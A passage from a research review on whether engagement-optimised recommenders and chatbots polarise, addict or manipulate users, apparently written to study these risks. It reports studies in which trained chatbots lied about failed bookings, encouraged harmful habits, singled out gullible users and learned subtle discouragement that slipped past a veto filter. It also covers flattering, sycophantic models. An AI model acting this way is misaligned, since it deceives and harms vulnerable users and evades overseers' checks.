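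The trained recommender then ran for 10,000 episodes with each user. With the two left-wing users, it mostly offered centrist and left-wing articles in the first quarter of an episode, which let it identify the type of user. In the second quarter it mainly offered right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half it mostly offered left-wing articles and collected the extra clicks. It did the reverse with right-wing users, so it had not simply learned to push everyone to the left. The same three phases appeared with four new users that were not used in training, some of them more extreme than the originals.

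The recommender mostly gave the centrist user the centrist articles they already liked. The polarisation rule doesn't apply to centrists, so the recommender couldn't change this user. The agent and its training were the same for every user, which makes this useful evidence that it treated the others differently because it could change them. The comparison is rough, though, since the centrist also had different tastes. Kasirzadeh and Evans define learned tampering using a counterfactual policy, which they would have had to obtain by retraining the recommender on users it couldn't change. They compared it with two simpler recommenders instead.

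Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that they had to define how articles change users in order to build the simulation, and they call their version greatly simplified. Their result is therefore not evidence that news recommenders polarise real readers. However, the agent found its plan without being told that users could change or that unpopular articles might increase its reward later.

Offering the strong left-winger even one right-wing article first is worthwhile only if it raises the probability that the user clicks on left-wing articles by more than about 2.6%. If the designers had chosen 2%, a recommender that already knew this user's politics would have done best to offer only left-wing articles.

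One of the two simpler recommenders offered random articles for the first third of the episode, then stuck to whichever source had done best. It earned about as much reward as the trained recommender. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept converging on the polarising policy when a less harmful one would have earned a similar reward. But the simpler recommender also benefited from polarisation. About three of its ten random articles would come from the side the user opposes, and in the example above, three are enough to raise the click probability from 0.40 to 0.53. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much a recommender could earn from users who never change.

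### When changing the user earns no extra clicks

Kasirzadeh and Evans suggested repeating their experiment with deep Q-learning. Sparr (2022) had already tried something similar with different simulated users in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, a master's thesis inspired by an early version of their paper. Sparr represents each user's political belief on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right) and sorts articles into seven categories on the same scale. If *d* is the distance between the user's belief and the article's position, the belief moves toward the article in proportion to *d*(1 − *d*²), so an article less than 1 away attracts the user and one further away repels them. For example, a user at −0.3 who reads an article at 0.2 moves right, but a user at −0.5 who reads one at 0.9 moves further left.

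Articles have no effect on a new user. Their influence grows as the user clicks, which Sparr intends to represent trust. Users who see too many articles they don't want may leave for good.

Sparr trained three agents that differed only in which clicks earned a reward, and compared them with random recommendations and a hand-written rule. Each faced the same 1,000 users for up to 500 recommendations:

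| Recommender | Clicks per recommendation | Share of users who left |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| Hand-written rule | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Trained on all clicks | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Trained on clicks on extreme articles | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Trained on clicks on moderate articles | 0.51 | 0.23 |

The agent that earned reward only for extreme articles drove most users to political positions of about −0.8 or 0.8. It first showed users who leaned slightly left or right mild articles from their own side, then switched to extreme ones once they were clicking regularly. It was least successful with centrists, nearly half of whom quit. The agent with the opposite reward drew users towards the middle, most of them to about −0.25 or 0.25.

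Sparr sees the lower click rates as a strong argument against deploying either agent. The argument is convincing for the moderating agent, which got nine fewer clicks per hundred recommendations than the agent trained on all clicks. But the polarising agent got only one fewer, which a company with a political motive might well accept.

The agent trained on all clicks is better evidence about engagement. It moved its users only a little, though it could have moved them much further. In Sparr's simulator, the chance of a click depends on how close the article is to the user's belief, so an extremist reading extreme news clicks no more often than a moderate reading moderate news. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulator, users click more once they are polarised, and the agent polarises them. The two results are compatible because changing users increases clicks only in the second simulator. The piano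 example also assumed that the man would watch far more after losing his patience. Otherwise, an agent would have little reason to wear it down.

Even so, users in Sparr's simulator changed without any such reason. The hand-written rule samples articles for the first 25 recommendations and then keeps offering the category with the highest click rate. Under this rule, the population gathered into seven narrow bands of belief, because each article pulls nearby users towards it. The rule does no planning, so a large shift in users' beliefs is weak evidence that a recommender has learned to cause one.

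### Users prone to compulsive use

Livella and colleagues studied compulsive habits in simulated users, a problem closer to short-sightedness. Their dual-system users, who decide partly by planning and partly by habit, were paired with several recommenders. The first, an aggressive one, has two engagement modules, each of which receives a reward of 1 when the user accepts a recommendation and −1 when the user refuses. They ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each kind of user and gave the simulated behaviour in every stretch of 200 steps one of four labels, which are not diagnoses. "Addicted" users choose short-term rewards too often, "healthy" ones follow the best long-term policy, "balanced" ones alternate between social media and healthier activities, and the fourth label covers users with no dominant strategy.

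Among users who found most of the content addictive, addicted behaviour became the norm. Users who found most of it non-addictive gradually left the platform and adopted healthier strategies. Balanced use was rare in both cases.

The researchers then replaced one of the engagement modules with a module that discourages long sessions, earning 1 when the user avoids content and losing 1 for prolonged use. Addiction fell and balanced use became more common, but many users eventually stopped using the platform altogether, which few companies would want. Slowing the engagement module's learning helped because it gave the other module more time to adapt. Training the two modules as a pair, so that each response from the user updated both, worked best. This substantially reduced addiction in all the populations and still worked with 16 kinds of content instead of 4.

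Livella and colleagues report that the paired system reduced addiction without sacrificing engagement. Their three-page paper gives no percentages for either, so it is hard to judge the trade-off. A platform would want to know whether engagement stayed the same or fell by, say, 5%.

An addicted user in this model has learned a habit, which he could in principle unlearn if the platform's rewards changed. He looks impatient because he takes quick rewards and suffers for them later, so a researcher who estimated γ_user from his choices might wrongly conclude that it had fallen. The simulation shows how a recommender that doesn't plan ahead can entrench compulsive use among susceptible people, which differs from learning to make people susceptible.

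### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

A chatbot can influence its users through what it tells them, and their approval is a form of engagement. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to win approval from simulated users in four settings:

| Setting | Situation | Replies per conversation | What the chatbot learned |
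|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants encouragement for a harmful habit | 1 | To encourage it |
| Booking | The user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | 2 | To lie about the booking or discourage the user from making it |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful | 2 | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | The user asks a question that reveals an opinion | 1 | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

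The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already received safety training. Another language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. In each round of training, the researchers collected new conversations and treated the best-rated sixteenth as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They then used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) to make the chatbot more likely to give replies like those in the first group and less likely to give replies like those in the second. KTO suits this feedback because it requires only a thumbs up or thumbs down for each reply, whereas many other methods require people to compare two replies to the same message.

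Before training, the chatbot was almost entirely harmless, apart from some of the advice conversations and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards wonders about stealing medication to pay for more. The trained chatbot calls the plan clever and suggests how to keep anyone from noticing. In later therapy runs, the share of harmful replies to susceptible users reached 100% for the most dangerous topics. Across all topics, the researchers estimated that their automated judge could have detected a share of at most about 85%, because it did not count encouragement to overeat or overspend as harmful unless it knew that the user was gullible.

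Larger models did not avoid the problem. Harmful behaviour also rose significantly in Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

Harm is unusually rewarding in the simulation because the booking tool always fails, and users who follow the harmful advice have a good experience and then rate the chatbot more highly. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic but argue that it is enough for a small minority of real users to respond this way. They tested whether a chatbot would learn to single out such a minority.

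In this test, some therapy users were "gameable", meaning they approved of encouragement for their bad habits, while the others preferred sound advice. Notes on each user described the gameable ones as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Such behaviour is hard to notice in results averaged over all users. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored no worse than the original chatbot.

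The users in this experiment are already short-sighted. Williams and colleagues list users' myopia among the reasons feedback can be misleading, since people may approve of a reply today and suffer the consequences much later. The therapy chatbot exploits this weakness, but nothing in the set-up would let it lower a user's γ_user. Confidence may be more directly involved. The pharmacist is sure that a big win is coming, and the chatbot supports this belief. If she were a real person, her estimate of her chances might well rise, but the experiment measured only her approval.

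The researchers also gave one trained chatbot a private scratchpad and told it to examine its motives before replying. It nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, even when that required misreading the user's situation. With one man addicted to methamphetamine, it also reasoned that agreeing with him would keep him in therapy. Williams and colleagues caution that such written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answers, so it is uncertain evidence of a strategy.

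### Safeguards that backfired

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harm. The first, mixing ordinary safety examples into every round of training, helped little, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those scores might think the problem had gone away.

The second was a veto, in which another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and removed the harmful ones before the chatbot could learn from them. The researchers tried a general instruction, a written set of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. They also tried using the vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. Vetoes often reduced harm, but no version was clearly the best.

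The booking chatbot reacted worst to having a veto in place. It stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and learned instead to discourage users from taking the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This kept users from discovering the error and was subtle enough to pass the veto, even though the researchers had told the vetoing model that users couldn't see the booking tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

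In the therapy and politics settings, the veto removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful because it learned from borderline replies that the veto let through. A similar filter for patience might have the same weakness, because a clip that lowers γ_user slightly would look harmless to any judge who saw it alone. This is an inference that nobody has tested.

### Was the chatbot told whom to manipulate?

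A critic on an online forum objected that the paper's title and abstract overstated the results. The critic thought an accurate title would say that the chatbot was "directly told if that user is easily manipulable". The notes identified the vulnerable users, so the chatbot had not worked out who they were. The critic also called the experiment a toy demonstration and took the main lesson to be that end users shouldn't be the main source of feedback.

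Micah Carroll, one of the two lead authors, replied (as micahcarroll) and conceded that the notes were a poor design choice made too early, and that "scheming" was the wrong word for the finding. A caption had also wrongly described a rise in one sycophancy score as small. But Carroll denied that the notes explained the result. Carroll argued that the chatbot could learn from them who was gullible but not whom to manipulate, and that a model with safety training would at first be more careful with a gullible person. Carroll also pointed out that all users share some weaknesses. In the booking setting, no user can see the tool fail, so the chatbot doesn't need to single anyone out.

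The paper describes follow-up experiments that remove the hint in different ways, using a population in which half the users were gameable:

- In one, the notes differed only in whether the user liked red or blue. The chatbot learned to target people who liked red, and did so faster than with the original notes.
- In another, there were no notes and the users' opening messages gave little away. The chatbot struggled to tell users apart when it could reply only once, but managed easily with two replies.
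- In the last, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so it could tell them apart only by talking to them. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

The colour experiment shows that the behaviour doesn't depend on the word "gullible". Because the colour identifies vulnerable people perfectly, the experiment doesn't test whether a chatbot can find them unaided. The last experiment shows that it can, although with many mistakes.

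Those mistakes would matter more if gameable users were rare. Suppose 20 users in 1,000 are gameable and the chatbot is no better at recognising them than in the last experiment. It would give harmful replies to 15 of the 20 and to 196 of the other 980. Only about 7% of the people who received harmful replies would approve of them, so training would presumably discourage such replies. Williams and colleagues expect the error rates to depend on how many users are gameable. The evidence for the finding about 2% of users therefore comes from the experiments with clear notes. The finding may still apply to a real chatbot that remembers earlier conversations, since those could reveal as much as the notes did.

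The critic also cited an Anthropic experiment in which language models tampered with their own reward in only 7 of 36,000 cases. Carroll, too, found the contrast with manipulation surprising, and guessed that manipulation was easier to discover because small steps towards it already improved the agent's ratings. If so, the danger depends on whether mild versions of a harmful strategy increase the agent's reward. In the piano example, the first two manipulative clips earn the agent less reward than neutral ones would, so that strategy would be harder to learn than flattery.

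### Related experiments since 2024

No direct replication of the chatbot study seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The nearest follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), trained on signals from real users. It rewarded a chatbot partly for replies likely to earn a "Love Reaction", with either a moderate or an aggressive weight on that reward. Users had often loved messages that ended with an affectionate goodbye. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with the moderate weight and 2.8% with the aggressive one, which also produced some replies that repeated the word over and over. Like the simulated therapist, the chatbot learned to exploit a quirk in the feedback, but the result was silly and easy to spot. Training for safety and helpfulness at the same time largely preserved both, and the researchers found that adjusting the weights effectively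 limited the problem.

In other studies, researchers tell a chatbot to manipulate people instead of waiting to see if it learns to. In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (2025), agents told to steer simulated users towards bad decisions used flattery, anxiety and reassurance. Users accepted the bad recommendation in 36% of scenarios when the agent could plan, compared with 15% when there was no conversation. Models evidently have the skills to manipulate, but such an experiment can't show whether a reward for engagement would lead them to do so. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) notes that none of the earlier work it reviews, including the study by Williams and colleagues, measured whether a model exploits a weakness that a user has disclosed when a third party, such as a business, sets the model's goal.

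*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies the agent's confidence rather than the user's. A user decides whether to do a task herself or hand it to an agent, which reports how confident it is of succeeding. The agent has an incentive to get the work but also to protect its reputation. A language model in this position claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it had been told it would probably fail. Such overclaiming could affect p_user indirectly, because an underconfident user who hands over a task never finds out that she could have done it.

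### How far ahead, for how long, and to whom

The four main studies differ in how far ahead the agent could look and in what happened to the user:

| Study | Agent's horizon | What changed in the user | How long the change could last | Changed or exploited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh and Evans | 30 recommendations | Probability of clicking on political articles | Rest of the episode | Changed, as part of a learned plan |
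| Sparr | Up to 500 recommendations | Political belief | Until other articles moved it | Changed, mainly when the reward favoured it |
| Livella and colleagues | Current response only | Habits | Until the user learned otherwise | Changed, without planning |
| Williams and colleagues | One or two replies | In the advice setting, a decision | No lasting change modelled | Mostly exploited |

The agents that planned furthest ahead interacted with the simplest simulated users, whose politics were represented by one or three numbers, while the agent with the most lifelike users could plan only a reply or two ahead. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly. They attribute this to their training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for longer conversations improve. That is plausible,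 but their experiments don't test it.

They call the chatbot's behaviour "feedback gaming" because "tampering" suggested to them a deeper and more lasting change, such as a change in the user's values. By that standard, only the recommender studies involve tampering. However, none of the four studies reports removing the agent to see whether the user recovers, so none has tested whether the effect lasts. Kasirzadeh and Evans's episodes, for example, end with the thirtieth article, while the user is still polarised.

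## Do engagement-driven systems change patience and confidence in real people?

Nobody appears to have measured how an agent trained for engagement affects a real person's patience (γ_user) or perceived chance of success (p_user). Researchers have tested parts of the question. Some trained an agent to steer people's choices, others gave people a flattering chatbot and asked how sure they felt afterwards, and others compared the patience of heavy and light phone users. Most experiments lasted a single session. The main exception, a three-week study of flattery, found no significant change in how highly people rated themselves.

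### An agent trained to steer people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, came closest to the simulations. They used reinforcement learning to train agents to control people's choices. Learning by trial and error on volunteers would have taken too long, so for each task they first trained a neural network to predict people's choices, using data from people whom no agent was trying to steer. The agent learned to control this network and was then tested on new people recruited online.

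In one task, 157 people repeatedly chose between a left and a right square on a screen, and saw a smiling face whenever their choice earned a reward. The agent's goal was to make them prefer one of the squares. Before each choice, it set which squares would give a reward, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the 100 choices. Someone who always chose left would therefore have earned as much as someone who always chose right. Even so, people chose the agent's target square 70% of the time on average, compared with 50% for someone with no preference.

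The agent managed this by hiding the other square's rewards. In simulations, it rewarded the target square when it predicted the person would pick it, and used up the other square's rewards on trials when it predicted the person would not pick that one. For example, some simulated people tried the other square, got nothing and went straight back to the target, so the agent learned to put a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

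Such tactics depend on a good model of the person. The agent trained on a network modelled on people got that network to choose the target 76% of the time, while an agent trained on simple Q-learners got it to do so only 58% of the time. The recommenders that learned to polarise users were also trained on very simple simulated people, so their strategies might work poorly on real ones.

The effect was smaller in a second task, where 139 people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The agent could only choose the order of the shapes, and it had no access to people's responses. People made 11.7 mistakes on average in 350 trials, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

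The third task was a ten-round investment game. In each round, the person received 20 units of money and could entrust some of it to the agent. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the agent decided how much to give back. One agent, rewarded for its own earnings, repaid generously at first to win trust, then cut its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. A second agent, rewarded for making the two players' total earnings equal, narrowed the gap between them. The first agent earned significantly more from its 209 investors than the second did from 155 others.

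Like the app in the piano example, the first investment agent gave up reward early to get more later. An agent can therefore learn a multi-step plan on simulated people and carry it out on real ones. It is less clear what these agents changed in people. In the task with the squares, participants may have come to underestimate how often the other square gave a reward, which would mean p_user fell for that choice. But Dezfouli and colleagues recorded choices, not beliefs, and each task ended when the agent stopped, so they could not see whether any change lasted.

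### Hidden goals and difficult goodbyes

Chatbots can also steer decisions that more closely resemble everyday ones. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, randomly assigned 233 people to one of three AI assistants and to hypothetical dilemmas about either money or emotions. Each dilemma had one good option and three harmful ones, and people rated the options before and after talking to the assistant. One assistant was designed to help, and the other two to covertly promote a harmful option. One of those two was also given a set of established psychological tactics.

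In the emotional dilemmas, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the second assistant and 41.5% with the third, compared with 12.8% with the helpful one. The effect also appeared in the financial dilemmas, but the paper gives inconsistent figures. The abstract reports harmful switches in 62.3% of cases with the second assistant and 35.8% with the helpful one, while the results section reports 61.4% and 28.3%. The psychological tactics added little to the effect. Most people found the manipulative assistants helpful, and in the emotional dilemmas fewer than one in ten mentioned signs of a hidden motive.

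Sabour and colleagues also found that people with lower self-esteem were more likely to switch to a harmful option in the financial dilemmas. If that holds more widely, a loss of confidence could make someone easier to influence later. However, the assistants followed instructions to manipulate, participants had no money at stake, and they gave their final ratings straight after the conversation.

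Companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, are more directly linked to engagement, since most earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how these chatbots respond when a user says goodbye. A language model played the user, chatted briefly with popular apps and then said it was leaving. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the chatbot used a manipulative tactic, such as trying to make the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something it had yet to tell them.

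The researchers then tested such replies on 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. The replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, and the replies made them more likely to say they would give up the app. This is a real-life example of the gap between engagement and welfare in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

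None of this shows that people's patience or confidence changed. A person who stays to hear a chatbot's secret may be just as patient as before, and may dislike the app more. The audit also doesn't show where the behaviour came from. It could come from training for engagement, a developer's instructions, or the many clingy goodbyes in the text that language models are trained on.

### Flattery and certainty

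Most research on confidence has used chatbots that researchers told to flatter people. These studies can show how flattery affects people, but not whether an agent rewarded for engagement would learn to flatter. They measure either how certain people are of their opinions or how well calibrated they are on a puzzle, and never p_user.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people in total. Participants had a short conversation with a chatbot about a divisive issue, such as gun control or abortion, and rated their opinion and their certainty before and after it. Flattering chatbots made people more extreme in their opinions and more certain of them, while chatbots that challenged people had the opposite effect.

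The third experiment, with 1,183 people, separated the effects of facts and validation. Some chatbots gave facts, while others only validated the person or disagreed (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*). One-sided facts accounted for most of the effect on certainty, and validation for most of the enjoyment. A company that toned down its chatbot's compliments might therefore make it less pleasant without making users less sure of themselves.

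Rathje and colleagues also found that flattery led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. These ratings are closer to p_user because they are beliefs about oneself. But someone can think they are smarter than most people and still doubt that an evening's practice will get them through a difficult passage.

Flattery also affects how people judge their own conduct. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined a dispute in which an online crowd had judged them in the wrong, then read a reply that sided either with them or with the crowd. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives over eight rounds of chat.

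| Experiment | Participants | Increase in feeling "in the right" (7-point scale) | Fall in willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the tone of the reply | 804 | 2.07 | 1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, varying the supposed author | 801 | 1.55 | 1.04 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 1.03 | 0.49 |

A friendlier tone made no significant difference to these effects, and neither did telling people that a human had written the reply.

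The figures show the difference between the effects of flattery and those of a less agreeable reply. In the imagined disputes, that reply sided with the crowd against the participant, so it may well have made people less sure that they were right. If so, part of the gap comes from this criticism rather than from flattery. This matters because an agent that creates overconfidence has done more to someone than one that fails to correct it.

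### When the truth is known

To study calibration, researchers need a belief they can check. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, used a puzzle in which people try to work out a rule from number sequences. They told 557 participants that 2-4-6 fitted the rule. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. After the first round, a chatbot chose the sequences.

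A reasonable person can be misled without any flattery. Suppose a participant thinks the narrow rule and the true rule are equally likely, and that 10 sequences fit the narrow rule while 100 fit the true one (these numbers are invented). The chatbot offers 8-10-12, which fits both. If the participant assumes the chatbot picked at random from the sequences that obey the rule, this one is ten times as likely under the narrow rule, so belief in the narrow rule should rise from 50% to 91%. A second example raises it to 99%. But the chatbot chose both examples to match the participant's guess, so they give no evidence about which rule is right.

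A random example of the true rule would fit the participant's narrower guess only one time in ten, and the other nine times the participant would see at once that the guess was wrong. Batista and Griffiths prove that when examples are chosen to fit the user's guess, a population of such reasoners gets no closer to the truth on average, while each becomes more confident.

The chatbots in the experiment differed in how they chose examples:

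| Examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Left to an ordinary chatbot (GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot had no instructions about which examples to choose, yet the results were statistically equivalent to those of the chatbot told to confirm people's guesses. This makes it the best evidence here that an unmodified product can harm calibration, at least in a puzzle that takes about five minutes. Even so, it raised confidence by only 5.4 points. The large difference between the groups arose mainly because random examples showed people that they were wrong. (More people in that group also dropped out before giving a final rating, 16.1% compared with 1.8% of those whose examples fitted their guesses.)

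Batista and Griffiths list several possible reasons for the chatbot's behaviour. Training on user ratings may have rewarded agreement, but the chatbot may also have treated a request for help as a request to check the guess.

### Three weeks of flattery

If one conversation makes people surer of themselves, many conversations might have a larger effect. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested this by randomly assigning 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks. The researchers chose situations where the person was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so that uncritical support could do harm.

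The results for confidence were mostly null. When comparing themselves with the average person, people with the flattering chatbot rated themselves 0.06 standard deviations higher than the neutral group did, which was not statistically significant. Based on the reported p-value, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.17. The flattering chatbot group was also slightly more inclined to rate themselves above particular people they knew, but this difference was not significant either. Their intellectual humility did not change.

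People whose chatbot flattered them felt more certain of their views after each conversation than people whose chatbot challenged them, but not more certain than the neutral group. This fits the suspicion that part of flattery's apparent effect on confidence comes from the absence of criticism. That can't explain everything, because Rathje and colleagues measured people's certainty before and after the conversation and found that it rose. The results may differ because their topics were political, and a chatbot can offer plenty of one-sided facts about politics.

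The rise in self-ratings that Rathje and colleagues found after one conversation could also be real but short-lived. In a model where traits recover between sessions, a high recovery rate would produce a brief rise after each conversation but no build-up over three weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues measured self-ratings only at the beginning and end, so a brief effect would look the same as no effect in their data.

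People's relationships did change a little. With the flattering chatbot, the gap between how inclined people were to ask friends and family for advice and how inclined they were to ask the chatbot was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale (0.19 standard deviations). They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7), although they spent no less time with other people. The shift towards the chatbot appeared early and persisted for the three weeks, but people were using the chatbot throughout, and no survey checked whether the shift would continue after they stopped, which would be necessary to show a durable effect.

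A reward based on approval or return visits would still favour flattery. When Ibrahim and colleagues let another 500 people try all three kinds of chatbot without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. In the two experiments in an earlier version of Cheng, Lee and colleagues' paper (2025), people rated flattering replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again.

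All these studies look for inflated confidence. In the piano example, the video app would gain from making the man doubt that practice will get him anywhere, but none of the experiments tests whether software can do this. In the closest result, chatbots that challenged people made them less certain of their political opinions. But people tended to avoid those chatbots when they had a choice, so an agent rewarded for engagement would have to lower confidence in a way that users enjoyed more.

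### Phones, short videos and patience

Several studies have found that people who use their phones more also discount the future more steeply. *Likes and impulsivity* uses records of phone use instead of people's memories and finds that time spent on two categories of app predicts discounting. *Temporal distortion may mediate the association between problematic mobile gaming and delay discounting* describes research that used the iPhone's own usage tracker and found the link for social and gaming apps. *Frequency of Social Media Use Is Associated with Delay Discounting* (Walton, Moss and colleagues, 2024) also reports an association in 120 adults aged 55 and over.

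Such correlations would appear even if apps had no effect on patience. Suppose some people have a γ_user of 0.9 and others 0.7, and phone use can't change either value. With three piano passages left to learn and accurate confidence, the first group keeps practising, while the second gives up and has its evenings free for videos. A survey would then find a link between heavy use and impatience only because impatient people had more time to watch.

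Following the same people over time gives slightly better evidence. PsyPost's *Short form video addiction erodes teens ability to handle school stress* describes a study of teenagers led by Guanxing Xiong at South China Normal University. The researchers suspected that endless quick rewards change how teenagers think about time. They tracked "academic buoyancy", the ability to recover from ordinary setbacks such as a bad mark. According to LEADx's *New Research*, which seems to describe the same study, teenagers who reported more video addiction at the start had lower buoyancy six months and a year later. A weaker sense of the future accounted for much of the link.

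If videos do weaken teenagers' sense of the future, that would be close to what the models predict, though this sense is not the same as a discount factor. It may be nearer to Newall and Peacey's idea that some people don't look far ahead. But LEADx also reports that the relationship ran in the other direction. A third factor, such as trouble at home, could drive both a teenager's viewing and their response to a bad mark, even if one happened before the other.

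*Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) reports a randomised experiment in which researchers paid users of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, either to switch off its personalised recommendations or to stop using the app for four weeks. Neither change affected people's cognitive ability or how polarised their opinions were. Those who had switched off personalisation used Douyin less afterwards than a control group did, and reported working or studying more efficiently. Those who had stopped using the app returned to their usual level of use, and their mental health was, surprisingly, worse.

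The fall in use after personalisation was switched off outlasted the intervention. Four weeks without tailored videos may have made people more patient. But they also came to think less of Douyin, and either that or a broken habit could explain the fall without any change in patience. The reported outcomes do not include discounting, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

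Gong, Li and Zhang (2025) ran an experiment, *The Impact of Algorithmic Recommendation on Time Preference*, with patience as the main outcome. They asked a treatment group to turn off algorithmic recommendations in their short-video apps, both in the laboratory and in daily life. This design suits the question because it changes the recommendations but leaves people free to watch whatever they like. Their trial registry entry describes the design but reports no result. They registered the trial in May 2025, two years after the intervention ended, so the entry isn't evidence that they chose the outcome before seeing the data.

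Entertaining clips might lower patience as a side effect, so even clear evidence that users became less patient would not show that an agent had learned to make them impatient.

### How companies train these systems

Whether an agent could learn to change users' patience or confidence depends partly on what companies reward, and they seldom publish the details. OpenAI has published the fullest account of a reward going wrong. In late April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users excessively.

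OpenAI explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025). It had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. Several changes had each looked beneficial, but the company concluded that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

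The episode shows that approval-seeking similar to what Williams and colleagues produced with simulated users can happen in a real product. The ratings were only one of several changes, though, so the episode can't be attributed to them alone. Because a thumbs-up rewards a single reply, this was short-term flattery rather than a long-term plan to change users. In its account, OpenAI describes the model's behaviour but does not report whether users became more confident.

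At least one large platform, the Chinese video app Kuaishou, has used reinforcement learning to bring users back sooner. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai et al., 2023) describes a recommender trained to shorten the total time between a user's visits over many sessions. Cai and colleagues report that it increased retention and that Kuaishou fully launched it. Such an agent has the long horizon that slow manipulation requires, but it may equally learn to serve better videos, since disappointed users come back less often. Cai and colleagues did not set out to measure changes in users' patience.

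Researchers have also begun to train recommenders on simulated engagement. In *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026), Li, Xu and colleagues, some of whom work at ByteDance, which owns Douyin, trained a language model to predict how a user will respond to a video. They selected 435,000 examples from a short-video platform's records of 2.5 million users and 636 million responses, such as likes, shares and comments. They then trained a smaller model to recommend items by having it try several on the simulated user and giving it a higher reward for those with better predicted ratings.

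This method is much the same as the one Dezfouli and colleagues used, in which an agent trains on a model of people before it interacts with real ones. In tests on past reviews of books, films and local businesses, the small recommender matched or beat much larger language models at picking the item a user had preferred. Li and colleagues did not test it on live users.

Their recommender has little incentive to manipulate users because, for each decision, it compares candidate items with the user's history held fixed and is rewarded only for the predicted response to each. It gets no extra reward for an item that would make the user more impatient next month. But their simulator is designed to allow each item and response to be added to the user's history before the next prediction. A company could run it over many sessions to train a recommender to plan ahead, without exposing real users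 to the recommender during training. Whether that recommender would learn to reduce users' patience would depend on whether the simulator had learned such changes from records of people who had experienced them.

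## How can a shift in a user's traits be measured and traced to the agent?

To establish that an agent has manipulated a user's patience or confidence, a researcher would have to show that the trait changed, that the agent caused the change, and that the change was bad for the user. Evidence for one of these does not establish the others. For example, a user may become less patient because of a new baby rather than the agent, or the agent may make him more patient in a way he welcomes.

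### Testing patience

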